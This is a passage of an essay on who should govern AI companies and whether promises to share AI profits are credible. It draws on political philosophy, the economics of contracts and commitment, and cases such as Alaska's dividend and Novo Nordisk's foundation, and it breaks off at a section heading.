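In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that many philosophers had misunderstood equality by treating it as a matter of who has how much. She defended relational equality, the view that equality is about how people relate to one another. In her account, people are equals when they owe one another reasons for what they do and nobody has to grovel to be heard.

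To show how people could receive equal shares and still have unequal standing, Anderson imagined the letters a "State Equality Board" might send with its compensation cheques. In one, the board insults people with few marketable talents by telling them that their more productive fellow citizens will let them share in what those citizens have produced.

Payments to workers replaced by AI could easily carry the same message. An equal dividend is better in this respect, because a chief scientist and an unemployed translator would receive the same amount for the same reason, and neither would have to prove hardship. This is an argument for a universal dividend over the payments to "specific populations" that Anthropic has mentioned.

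Anderson also wrote that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression", so a larger cheque would not compensate people for being shut out of decisions. But she did not want equality in everything. She thought people need whatever lets them stand as equals in society, which includes an equal vote in elections but not equal skill at cards. Whether it includes a say over AI depends on how much AI companies come to govern people's lives. A company that makes one useful product among many doesn't obviously owe the public a vote.

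### What a dividend cannot divide

Money is comparatively easy to share. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the wages of workers whose skills complement it and cuts the wages of those it can replace. Total output grows, so a tax on the winners can leave all workers better off. The model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax, which makes redistribution simpler than it would be in practice, but a larger total can still give everyone more.

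People offered an ordinary dangerous job can compare the risk with the wage and say no. A decision to release an AI model is made once for everybody. Suppose a release would bring each person $1,000 and a one in 10,000 chance of being killed. Someone who would accept that risk for $500 gains, but someone who would want $5,000 loses and can't avoid the danger by giving back the money.

| | Can each person have a separate share? | What can money do? |
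|---|---|---|
| **Profits** | Yes | Provide the whole benefit |
| **Use of AI tools** | Mostly, since a company can grant access person by person | Buy access |
| **Small accidents** | The harm falls on particular people | Compensate them |
| **A catastrophe** | No | Very little, since the payers may be gone too |
| **Values built into models** | Partly, since users can adjust some settings | Buy a different model, if there is one |
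| **The decision to release** | No | Compensate some of those who would have refused |

Some people may also bear the risk without getting any of the money. An $820 dividend paid only to Americans would leave 96% of the world's population exposed to the same accidents with no payment.

Pettit's theory covers accidents only in part. He treats interference as something an agent does knowingly, so a company that harms people through a mistake nobody could have foreseen has not dominated them. But he also thinks the law should correct imbalances that give some people the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests. Releasing a model without testing it properly would be an example of such indifference.

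The values built into a model affect people who never use it. A bank might use an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and an applicant can't change its settings. Hamilton discusses an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automated decisions could reduce domination, because software has no moods and leaves officials less discretion. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must be able to challenge the results, or the software may just carry out its makers' will. A dividend doesn't give a rejected applicant a way to challenge the decision.

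### Power for whoever uses it best

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Richard Arneson holds that a society should give power to whoever will produce the best results, judged impartially. This instrumental view treats a vote as a tool for getting those results. In an earlier essay, *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, he took up a line from a Brecht play, "things belong to people who are good for them".

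Arneson's main example is five strangers roped together on a steep mountain, three of them experienced climbers and two of them novices. The novices propose that everyone should have an equal say, since everyone's life is at stake. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, even if they have to impose their leadership. He argues that nobody has a right to join in a decision if their participation makes the decision worse and the mistakes harm other people.

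Arneson thinks the climbers should lead not only in emergencies, but also when the slope is gentler and a wrong turn means broken bones or a freezing night. He thinks the same holds if the mountain is so tall that the descent takes a lifetime.

Arneson also tests Pettit's view with a story about a troll under a bridge. The troll could stop anyone from crossing, but everybody knows it is completely committed to letting them pass. The troll dominates the travellers by Pettit's definition, yet they seem to be free by the eyeball test, because they have no reason to fear the troll or bow to it. Arneson adds that a harmless dominator might be worth having if it prevented people from abusing one another. A careful monopoly on dangerous AI could be such a case.

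The troll example is a good objection to Pettit's definition, but it supports AI companies' case less than it seems to. The travellers are safe because the troll's commitment is certain and everyone knows it. OpenAI, by contrast, has already abandoned a profit cap central to its original promise, and the public cannot verify what any company's leaders will want in ten years.

The climbing example is harder to dismiss, but the climbers have advantages that AI developers lack. They have brought people down other mountains, while nobody has yet managed AI far more capable than today's. The climbers also gain nothing by choosing a riskier route, whereas AI developers could earn billions from taking more risk.

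Arneson does not believe that experts have a right to rule. Giving power to the people who know most might produce better laws but worse lives, for instance because citizens without a vote would be less public-spirited. He supports democracy today because he expects it to work better than the alternatives under current conditions. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* similarly defends democracy over a centralised "meritocratic" system, because of the benefits of dispersing power. Anyone who judges control of AI by its results therefore has to compare the actual candidates, including the founders of particular companies, instead of assuming that experts would produce the best results.

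### The case for few hands

One practical argument for keeping dangerous technology in few hands is that the risk of disaster grows with the number of organisations that have it. If each organisation with a certain model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others, the yearly risk of at least one disaster is 1% with one organisation, about 10% with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and about 63% with a hundred. Sharing the technology could therefore be far more dangerous than sharing the profits.

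This argument supports limiting how many organisations have the model, because letting more people start something dangerous raises the risk. It does not imply that one organisation should decide alone when to release the model, since letting more people stop a dangerous release usually lowers the risk.

Robert Nozick defended owners on different grounds. He argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether people are entitled to their holdings depends on how they got them, and that there is no presumption in favor of equality. If people got their holdings fairly, in his view, nobody may seize them to make the distribution more equal, though the owners are free to give them away. Nozick would not have objected to Anthropic's founders pledging 80% of their shares, but he would have rejected a law that took half of those shares.

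Being affected by someone's choice doesn't automatically give you a legitimate complaint about it. In Nozick's example, a woman marries him instead of a rival suitor. The rival may lose a great deal, but nobody owes him cosmetic surgery to even up the contest. By the same reasoning, a company could argue that losing your job to its product doesn't entitle you to a seat on its board.

Nozick's argument supports builders' claim to keep their profits better than it supports their claim to control decisions about catastrophic risks. He held that people have rights over their own bodies, so a company that risks strangers' lives is risking something that belongs to those strangers. Even the claim to profits holds only if the companies acquired what they own fairly, and writers whose books they used without permission would dispute that.

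### Trustees as guardians

Trustees offer a middle position. They can take control away from people with money at stake without giving it to voters, who may know little about AI. The idea is very old. Watson's *On the Legitimacy of Democratic Government* describes a tradition that would give power only to guardians who know the right aims, have the skill to achieve them and are inclined to do so.

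People with all three qualities are hard to find. Anthropic's researchers know the models well but own stock, and its trustees, who have no money at stake, have little background in AI safety.

Arneson points to a more basic problem in choosing guardians. An exam can test what people know about public affairs, but nobody has a neutral test for good moral judgement. One response is to give power to people committed to a particular idea of justice, though he admits this approach had a horrible record under Soviet communism. A purpose trust with a few board seats is a very mild version of the same approach, and it relies on the existing trustees to recognise the right successors.

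The trustees answer to few people. At Anthropic, those people are all insiders or large stockholders. OpenAI's foundation has a limited connection to the public through the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but only voters in those states elect them.

Pettit distinguishes limits that citizens can impose on officials from ideals that officials are supposed to follow. A duty to humanity that humanity cannot enforce is closer to an ideal. Trustees who follow it faithfully may make excellent decisions, but everyone else still depends on their goodwill. By Pettit's standard, Anthropic's arrangement doesn't overcome the domination objection. OpenAI's does a little better, at least on the terms that an elected official can enforce.

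That judgement is somewhat too strong, because Pettit doesn't require absolute protection. He accepts that fear of disgrace can restrain powerful people, and he favours dividing power among bodies that check one another. Anthropic's founders and trustees do check each other, but this protects outsiders only if the two groups disagree and one takes the outsiders' side.

Kolodny would probably be more lenient. He thinks officials can hold power without being anyone's superior if, among other conditions, they use it for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions and answer to the public. Trustees can meet the first two conditions, but they don't answer to the public. People also don't have equal influence over them, though Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary.

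### Public vetoes

Moving control to the government would not remove the danger of domination. Roman republicans distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and a federal commission that ran every AI company could become a case of state domination. A more modest option is to leave the builders in charge but let a public body veto a short list of decisions, which might include releasing a model above a set level of danger, selling the company, and changing its mission.

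A veto of this kind fits Pettit's account of how people can restrain a government without becoming a new master. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly prevent collisions, but the rules give them no way to attack cyclists together. Similarly, a body that can only veto listed decisions can't order a company to spy on anyone or favour a political party.

Requiring approval from both the company and a public panel also answers part of the case for expert control, because the company's own experts must still approve. Suppose the company's board wrongly approves one dangerous model in five, and the panel does the same. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous model in 25 gets through. But requiring both approvals also delays safe models. If each body wrongly blocks one in ten, together they block 19%, some of which could have saved lives.

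The hard part is making the panel independent. If it sees only the company's own test results, it will tend to repeat the company's mistakes, and its veto will add little. It would need its own staff and access to the model. The company would also decide what to propose and when, so it could present a risky release as the only alternative to falling behind a rival. California has a weak version of this design in its right to advance notice of some changes at OpenAI, but that right doesn't include the power to refuse them.

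### Public seats on the board

Public directors would hear about decisions earlier than a veto panel would, and could also influence ordinary business. Their power would depend on the rest of the board. The table shows the effect of adding public seats to Anthropic's present seven, if each group's directors vote together.

| Trust | Founders | Public | Votes for a majority | Who can form a majority |
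|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | The trust alone |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | The trust with either other group |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Any two groups |

Adding two public directors would give them as much voting power as the trust's four. But the trust would lose its majority, and the founders could outvote it by winning over the public directors. If the trustees are the people most willing to delay a dangerous model, adding public seats could make a delay less likely. Giving the public two of the founders' seats instead would let the trust keep its majority, but the trust could then outvote the public directors on everything.

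Public directors would also sit in private meetings and owe legal duties to the company. To meet Pettit's standard, the public would have to be able to choose and remove them, and know enough about how they voted to do so sensibly.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly could hold the veto if its majority vote were binding instead of advisory. Arneson mentions this idea, developed by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, as a possible cure for the weak incentives in mass elections. A member of a 150-person assembly has much more reason to study AI than one voter among millions.

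The novices in the climbing example can decide whether the view from the summit is worth a one in 100 chance of dying, even though they shouldn't choose where to put the ropes. An assembly could likewise hear experts' estimates of a model's dangers and decide how much danger is acceptable. This way of dividing decisions is imperfect, since experts disagree about the estimates and somebody has to choose which experts speak.

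Random selection also does well on what Pettit calls the tough-luck test, which is that people who dislike a decision should have good reason to think they were unlucky and that the decision did not depend on anyone's hostility towards them. A fair draw provides that reason more clearly than a vote among seven founders. But the draw could also settle the result on a close question. If 40% of the population opposes a release, an assembly of 150 has about a 0.5% chance of starting with a majority against it. If 48% oppose it, the chance is about 28%, though members may change their minds during the hearings.

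The members go home when their work is over, so voters cannot punish them for a bad decision. Pettit's standard would therefore also require published reasons and a way to challenge the decision afterwards. Members who receive a dividend also have the same temptation as shareholders to approve a profitable risk. That temptation is slight when the dividend is $82 a year, but it would not be at $13,500, the figure in Altman's 2021 plan.

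A company could create such an assembly without a new law. Anthropic already has shares that carry votes but no income, and it could issue one to the assembly that carries only a veto over listed decisions. The founders and trustees would have to agree to this, and the charter would have to stop them from cancelling it later. They would also have to decide who is eligible for the draw. An assembly of Americans would leave out most of the people at risk, while a worldwide draw would give each person about a one in 55 million chance of a seat.

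## What would make a promise to share AI profits credible?

A promise to share AI profits, like a citizens' assembly's veto, is secure only if those who grant it can't cancel it later. A company may sincerely promise the money while it wants goodwill and the profits are far off, then find the promise very expensive once they arrive. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise may no longer suit the company when it falls due and nobody can compel the company to keep it.

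### When is it worth breaking a promise?

Suppose a company has promised a share *s* of its profit *R*. Let *L* be everything it would lose by breaking the promise, including lawsuits, departing staff and customers, and new taxes. A company that cares only about money will keep its word as long as

*L* ≥ *sR*.

If the promised share of profit, *s*, is 20% and the company's loss from breaking the promise, *L*, is $50 billion, the company does better by paying until profit reaches $250 billion. At a profit of $1 trillion it owes $200 billion, so it comes out $150 billion ahead by refusing to pay. So a promise that depends on enormous profits is weakest when the company owes most, unless *L* grows too.

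This problem is harder for the Windfall Clause because its rates rise with profit. On the illustrative schedule, a company owes $251 billion on a profit of $2.4 trillion and $8.2 trillion on a profit ten times as large. *L*, the loss from breaking the promise, would therefore have to grow about 33-fold to keep pace. But if breaking a promise always cost a quarter of profit, the company would lose more by breaking a promise to share 20% than by keeping it, however large the profit.

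Founders may keep a promise simply because they made it. The inequality matters if they change their minds or other people take over. It also assumes that outsiders can recognise a breach. If a board has promised to give generously whenever it sees fit, nobody can show that it broke its word, so *L* is close to zero.

### Reputation and its limits

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how English kings could make their promises to repay loans credible. A ruler can try to win lenders' trust by keeping promises over many years or by accepting rules that prevent him from breaking them. North and Weingast found that a good record was seldom enough, because a king who might lose his throne in this year's war cares little about borrowing cheaply in ten years' time.

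The same thing could happen to an AI company. Suppose a good reputation is worth $5 billion a year to it. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, its reputation is worth $50 billion in total, the *L* in the example above. If it fears that a rival is about to overtake it and discounts at 50%, the total falls to $10 billion, and the 20% promise fails once profit passes $50 billion.

Medieval kings also turned on their old lenders when they found a more plentiful source of money. Very large profits would let a company pay for its own computers, so it would no longer need investors' trust.

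After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. Historians dispute how much of this the new rules explain, partly because interest rates didn't fall straight away. But the rules could have reassured lenders, because the people who would lose from a broken promise could stop the Crown from breaking it. This limit also helped the government, since lenders will offer more to a borrower who can't cheat them. An AI company might similarly win public support or lighter regulation by making a promise it couldn't take back.

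### What the contract leaves out

No contract can cover everything AI might do to a business. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights a contract lists from residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide everything the contract leaves out. In their view, owning something means holding the residual rights. In one example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book, then finds that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it and can charge accordingly.

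A promise to share profits has many such gaps. Somebody has to decide what counts as a cost, which company in a group records a sale, and whether to pay dividends or build another data centre. The people in control can decide each of these in their own favour without breaking the contract.

Hart and Moore argued in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) that a firm can get a share of another firm's profits by contract, so it needs ownership only if it wants control. This supports hybrid schemes, which also separate control from a claim on profits, but it applies only to profits that a court can verify. Grossman and Hart's model also includes private benefits that never appear in the accounts and that no contract can transfer. If an AI company kept its best model for its founders' own projects instead of selling access, most of the benefit could be private in this sense.

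Giving outsiders control also has a drawback, because it can discourage worthwhile investment. Hart and Moore give the example of a chef on a luxury yacht who can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon would value at 240. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 120 and gains 20 from the training. If the skipper owns it, the chef also needs the skipper's agreement. Splitting the 240 three ways leaves the chef with only 80, which is less than the training costs, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine.

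A public body with power over everything an AI company did could discourage investment, leaving less profit to share. A veto only over changes to the promise should discourage it much less, because the builders wouldn't need the public's agreement to run the business. Hart makes the general point in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that giving one owner all the residual rights is sometimes more efficient than splitting them and sometimes less.

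### Why the rich gave away the vote

During the 19th century, the elites of most Western countries extended the vote to poorer people, who could then use it to tax the elites. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites feared revolution and that nobody would have believed a promise of money alone.

In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution in some years but not in others. When the threat is real, the rich can offer either money or the vote. The rich stop paying when the threat passes, but the model assumes that nobody can take back the vote. Once the poor can vote, their majority sets the tax rate every year, even when they can't threaten a revolution.

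Suppose a transfer is worth $1,000 a year to each poor person, and that people value a payment due next year at 95% of the same payment today.

| Years in which the poor can threaten revolt | Value of a promise of money | Value of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $2,900 | $20,000 |
| 5 in 10 | $10,500 | $20,000 |
| 9 in 10 | $18,100 | $20,000 |

The rich can keep control and still credibly promise to share their money if the threat of revolution is nearly constant, because they will have to pay again next year. If the threat is rare, they can stop paying once it passes, so money now is a poor substitute for power later. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a sustained threat may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

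They accept that changing values, rival factions looking for supporters, and pressure from the middle class probably played a part, but they still think the threat of revolution was the main reason the poor got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) offers a more positive motive for a related concession. Elites may grant other people secure property to attract investment.

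An AI company that offers the public shares while Congress is considering a bill to take half of its stock resembles the rich when they fear a revolt. The offer may be generous, but the public has to ask whether the company will honor it after the bill dies. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that political institutions affect who will hold power in future as well as who benefits today.

### Ways to make the promise stick

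The simplest remedy is to hand over shares early. If a company promises 20% and gives half of that to an independent recipient at the start, only the other 10% is still at risk, and an *L* of $50 billion protects the promise up to a profit of $500 billion instead of $250 billion. The builders give up those shares immediately, whether or not a windfall comes.

Even so, the people in control could reduce the value of the shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $100 each, and the public owns five. If the company sells 50 new shares to insiders for $50 each, every share falls to about $83, and the public loses a sixth of its money. One protection is to give the public the same kind of shares as large investors. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, and both hold Class N shares, as the Public Benefit Fund does. A cheap sale to insiders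 would hurt those two companies as well, and they can afford to fight it in court.

Giving the recipients votes would let them defend the promise themselves. Full voting rights would reduce the builders' control over the business and, as the yacht example suggests, weaken their reason to invest. A vote limited to changes in the promise would take away only their freedom to back out. A very large group of recipients would still need representatives to cast that vote, and the company might win those representatives over.

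Outside enforcement works differently, because it makes *L* grow with profit. Let *p* be the chance that a court forces the company to pay in full, and let *C* be the other costs of breaking the promise. On average, refusing to pay saves the company only (1 − *p*)*sR*, so the promise holds while

*C* ≥ (1 − *p*)*sR*.

With *C* at $50 billion, *s* at 20% and a 90% chance of enforcement, the limit rises from $250 billion to $2.5 trillion. The builders would have to open their accounts to inspection and give up the right to adjust the terms when circumstances changed. Jan Leike's objection to the Windfall Clause was in effect that *p* falls as *R* rises, because a richer company can spend more on fighting the case.

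AI companies already accept strict terms from their suppliers, but the displaced workers whom the Public Benefit Fund might help have no contract. By Zinner's account, Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and its suppliers' contracts cover what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay the rent. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages tied to delivery milestones for AMD's chips.

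A supermajority lock requires more than a simple majority of votes to change a promise. At Anthropic, where the founders have 50.1% of the general vote, they would need about a third of the Class A votes under a two-thirds rule and about four-fifths under a 90% rule. But cancelling a promise to the public would make nearly every stockholder richer, so even 90% might not be hard to reach. A lock is much stronger if the recipients must also agree to any change.

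Making a promise hard to change also makes its mistakes hard for the builders to fix. For example, the draft Windfall Clause could combine with a tax to take more than 100% of additional profit, and a company would want to be able to correct that. One compromise would let a simple majority increase the payments or fix technical faults, but require the recipients' consent for any cut.

Publishing the terms is the easiest step. It requires the builders to give up some privacy and gives critics an exact standard to hold them to. OpenAI kept many of its profit caps secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the nonprofit was losing as the caps changed. Publication does little if nobody can punish a breach, but customers, staff and courts can't react to a breach they don't know about. North and Weingast likewise saw formal limits as adding to reputation, useful in the emergencies when reputation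 fails.

### If nobody needs people's work

Much of *L* comes from people being useful. Staff can resign, customers can spend their money elsewhere, and governments listen to the workers who pay most of their taxes. If AI takes over the work, *L* may shrink as *R* grows.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to states. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes and to work as officials, police and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens, and better surveillance would make it easier to stop a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still receive a basic income and live well, but say people would have less and less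 influence over whether this continued.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare the effect AI could have with the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil or minerals. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power. AI could remove the first reason and weaken the second. They cite OpenAI's plan to remove its profit limits as an early sign of this.

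Oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and autocrats ruled both. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine cite attributes the generosity of most Gulf monarchies, Oman especially, to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who shares wealth because of such threats can return to repression later, which is the problem Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Norway did well because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. They also accept that incentives don't settle everything, since cultures and institutions resist change.

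*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the comparison with oil states is mistaken. The classic theory of such states concerns income from abroad that a few people can collect. An AI economy would depend on production at home, and its private owners could threaten to shut it down, much as workers can strike. But that threat would give the state a reason to listen to the owners, and would help the general public only if ownership were widespread.

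Their argument from elections is stronger. A leader in a democracy needs a winning coalition of voters, and if one company owned all the AI, voters could easily support taxing it heavily or taking it over. As long as elections decide who governs, most people can get a share without being economically useful. But this protects only people who can vote where the AI companies are. It also assumes that whoever controls the AI will obey the election result, and Kulveit and colleagues' point about automated armies is a reason to doubt that. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, or that AI agents might have their own reasons to want redistribution, but these possibilities are not much to rely on.

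Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. People organise and fight back when they see a threat coming, and the biggest disruption might come from the expectation of advanced AI instead of the technology itself. If so, *L* could be at its highest before AI companies earn their largest profits. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, reaches a similar practical conclusion from a gloomier starting point: governments should pass such taxes before they lose their reason to do so. (It overstates the curse by saying that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with the fall in child deaths.)

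### One test for every scheme

The table compares the schemes on the same five questions. It lists the two older OpenAI and Anthropic structures with votes or caps separately from the funds.

| Scheme | Already transferred | Left to discretion | Who can amend | Who can sue | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025)** | Nothing | Size of later caps; timing of payments | The nonprofit's board, with investors | Attorneys general | Profits above the caps |
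| **OpenAI Foundation's stake** | 26% of the shares at closing, plus a warrant | Size, timing and recipients of grants | The foundation's board, within terms agreed with two states | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Nothing for grants; more than a tenfold share price after 15 years for the warrant |
| **Anthropic's trust** | Power to elect four of seven directors; no income | Whom to elect | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | The company and some long-standing stockholders | It makes no payments |
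| **Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund** | 5% of the shares, to a company Anthropic owns | All payouts and any additions | Anthropic's board | Stockholders | Nothing for payouts; a 50% price rise allows an addition |
| **Windfall Clause** | Nothing, as no company has signed | Choice of recipients | The company and the distributor together | The distributor | Yearly profit above 0.1% of world output |
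| **American Equity Fund** | Nothing | Very little | Congress, within a constitutional limit on the rate | Unspecified | A yearly tax on companies above a set value |
| **OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund** | Nothing | Nearly everything | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| **Sanders's bill** | Nothing yet; half the stock if it passes | Amount, and whether to pay cash or fund services | Congress | Nobody, for a particular payment | A spending law |

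Only OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's fund have received shares, and only the foundation is legally separate from the company. None of the schemes gives an ordinary person a clear right to sue an AI company for a payment.

The inequality gives some idea of how safe Anthropic's fund is. If the company cancelled the fund's 5% stake, the other stockholders would gain unless the resulting scandal reduced Anthropic's value by more than 5%. That threshold stays at 5% however large the company grows, which is an advantage over a fixed *L*. But Anthropic's board could avoid most of the scandal by leaving the fund its shares and paying out very little. Independent trustees would guard against cancellation, and a minimum yearly payout would guard against the board withholding the money.

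OpenAI can't simply take back its foundation's shares, so the main risks are that new share issues will dilute the foundation's stake and that it will spend its money slowly. A right to buy enough of each new issue to keep its percentage would prevent dilution only if the foundation had the cash. Giving it free shares would solve that problem, but other investors would bear the cost, as they would under Sanders's bill. A minimum payout would address slow spending, and would be easier to arrange once OpenAI's shares trade publicly and the foundation can sell some.

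## Have earlier promises of this kind been kept?

A minimum payout is useful only if it is still paid when somebody wants to spend the money on something else. Alaska had one in state law for more than three decades before a governor cut it in half. Founders, companies and billionaires have also promised to share money or control, and several of their promises are old enough to judge.

### Alaska's dividend

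In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. In 1980 the legislature planned to pay residents a dividend that rose with each year they had lived in Alaska, which is close to a contribution claim. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated equal protection, and in 1982 the state paid its first dividends, of $1,000 each.

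The Alaska Supreme Court's 2017 opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, sets out the formula for later payments:

1. Take 21% of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years.
2. Move half of that into a dividend account.
3. Divide the account by the number of eligible residents.

The total payment is 10.5% of the fund's income over five years, or slightly more than half of an average year's income. Using five years of income keeps one bad year in the markets from wiping out the payment. For 2016 the formula gave about $1.36 billion, which means the fund had earned roughly $13 billion over five years.

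The legislature approved the full amount that May. In June, Governor Bill Walker, who faced a large budget deficit after oil prices collapsed, vetoed about half of it, and the legislature didn't override him. Eligible Alaskans received $1,022 each instead of about $2,000. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto his most difficult decision as governor and said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

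State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends by law, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto. The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected officials to set priorities every year. The court found that the 1976 amendment exempts only money going into the fund from this rule, so the constitution protects the fund's savings but doesn't guarantee a dividend.

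The formula is still in the statutes, but governors and legislators have set the payment in each year's budget since the veto. The payment was $1,600 in 2018 and $992 in 2020, and it has varied widely since. After inflation, the $1,000 paid in 2025 was worth less than a third of the first dividend.

Senator Sanders's bill has the same weakness, since Congress would have to release the money every year. A dividend for the whole world would be weaker still. Nearly every adult who lost money in 2016 could vote in Alaska, and the cut still stood, whereas most recipients of a global AI dividend would have no vote in the country that paid it. (Alaska has at least paid something every year since 1982, which is more than a fund with no required payout can guarantee.)

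Alaska's fund has also had an easier time than an AI fund would, because no former owners have kept trying to get the oil back.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway saves its oil revenue too, but it pays no individual dividend. Its fund is worth roughly $2 trillion and invests only abroad. Withdrawals go into the national budget. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should spend no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. Three percent of $2 trillion is $60 billion, or about $10,700 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, who receive it as public services and lower taxes.

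Norway's guideline isn't a legal limit, and it lets governments spend more in a downturn, as they did during the pandemic. Even so, Norway has followed it more closely than Alaska followed its own rule, which was stricter on paper. One likely reason is that Norway limits total spending from its fund and lets each parliament decide how to use the money, while Alaska's formula promised a fixed portion to one purpose regardless of the state's other expenses.

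That flexibility means no Norwegian has a personal claim to the money. This is less serious because Norwegians can vote out a government that wastes it. Anthropic could adopt a similar percentage for its Public Benefit Fund, but the people the fund is meant to help couldn't vote out its directors.

### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

The closest existing match to OpenAI's structure is probably Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. At the end of 2024 a foundation held about 28.1% of its capital but 77.1% of its votes, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*. The foundation has more votes than capital because it holds unlisted shares with ten times the normal vote. Of every 100 shares in the company, it has about 24 with ten votes each and four with one vote each, or 244 of the 316 votes.

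OpenAI's foundation started with a similar stake, 26%, but it has no minimum shareholding and its directors may give up control. The Danish foundation's articles require it to keep a majority of the votes, and it has also decided to hold at least 25.5% of the capital.

The arrangement does bring money to outsiders. In 2024 the foundation awarded about 10 billion kroner ($1.5 billion) for scientific, humanitarian and social purposes, or about 1% of the assets of the holding company that manages its investments. A mature drug company can pay for this out of its profits. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* shows 15.4 billion kroner of income from the foundation's companies in a year. OpenAI's foundation has no comparable source of money until it can sell shares.

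The foundation also says it supports company chairs who are independent of it. In 2025, after the share price fell sharply, the foundation wanted to replace much of the board at once. The chair, Helge Lund, preferred gradual change, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*. Lund and six other directors left. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that shareholders had elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair on 14 November. Sørensen led the foundation and had once run the company, so the foundation set aside its stated preference for an independent chair when it was unhappy with the results.

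The change at Novo Nordisk took a few weeks and, unlike OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, it lasted. But Novo Nordisk's foundation was trying to revive the business, so the company's staff and other shareholders had little reason to resist. OpenAI's directors, by dismissing Altman, had put a lucrative share sale at risk. The Novo Nordisk case is good evidence that a foundation can use its votes, but much weaker evidence that it can use them against the financial interests of staff and other shareholders.

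Relying on one company is also risky. Novo Holdings' total assets fell 34% in 2025, from 1.06 trillion kroner to 694 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*. OpenAI's foundation has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI, and a duty to keep a minimum stake would prevent it from fully diversifying.

### How long foundation-owned companies last

In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies like Novo Nordisk, and about 50,000 other companies, from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive for more than 40 years, compared with 10% of the rest.

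Part of that gap comes from how companies enter the sample. Founders often transfer a business to a foundation late in life, so a company that fails young never becomes foundation-owned. But even among companies that reached the age of 30, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by 60, compared with 80% of the others. Founders may also choose a foundation because they already run their companies cautiously, in which case foundation ownership would explain only part of the difference. When Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with family firms, they found no significant difference in how often the companies closed or merged.

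The 2018 study looked at whether companies survived, but didn't test their financial performance. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) had tested this for the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better. This was surprising because an owner with no personal interest in profit might be expected to tolerate waste.

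These findings support only part of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised. The 2018 study excluded mainly charitable foundations that treated their businesses as secondary. The foundations it covered exist above all to preserve a company, and they can do that without giving outsiders anything. Thomsen and colleagues also warn that this form of ownership suits companies that can finance much of their own growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous sums from investors, and each new round gives someone a reason to ask for different terms.

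### The Hershey sale

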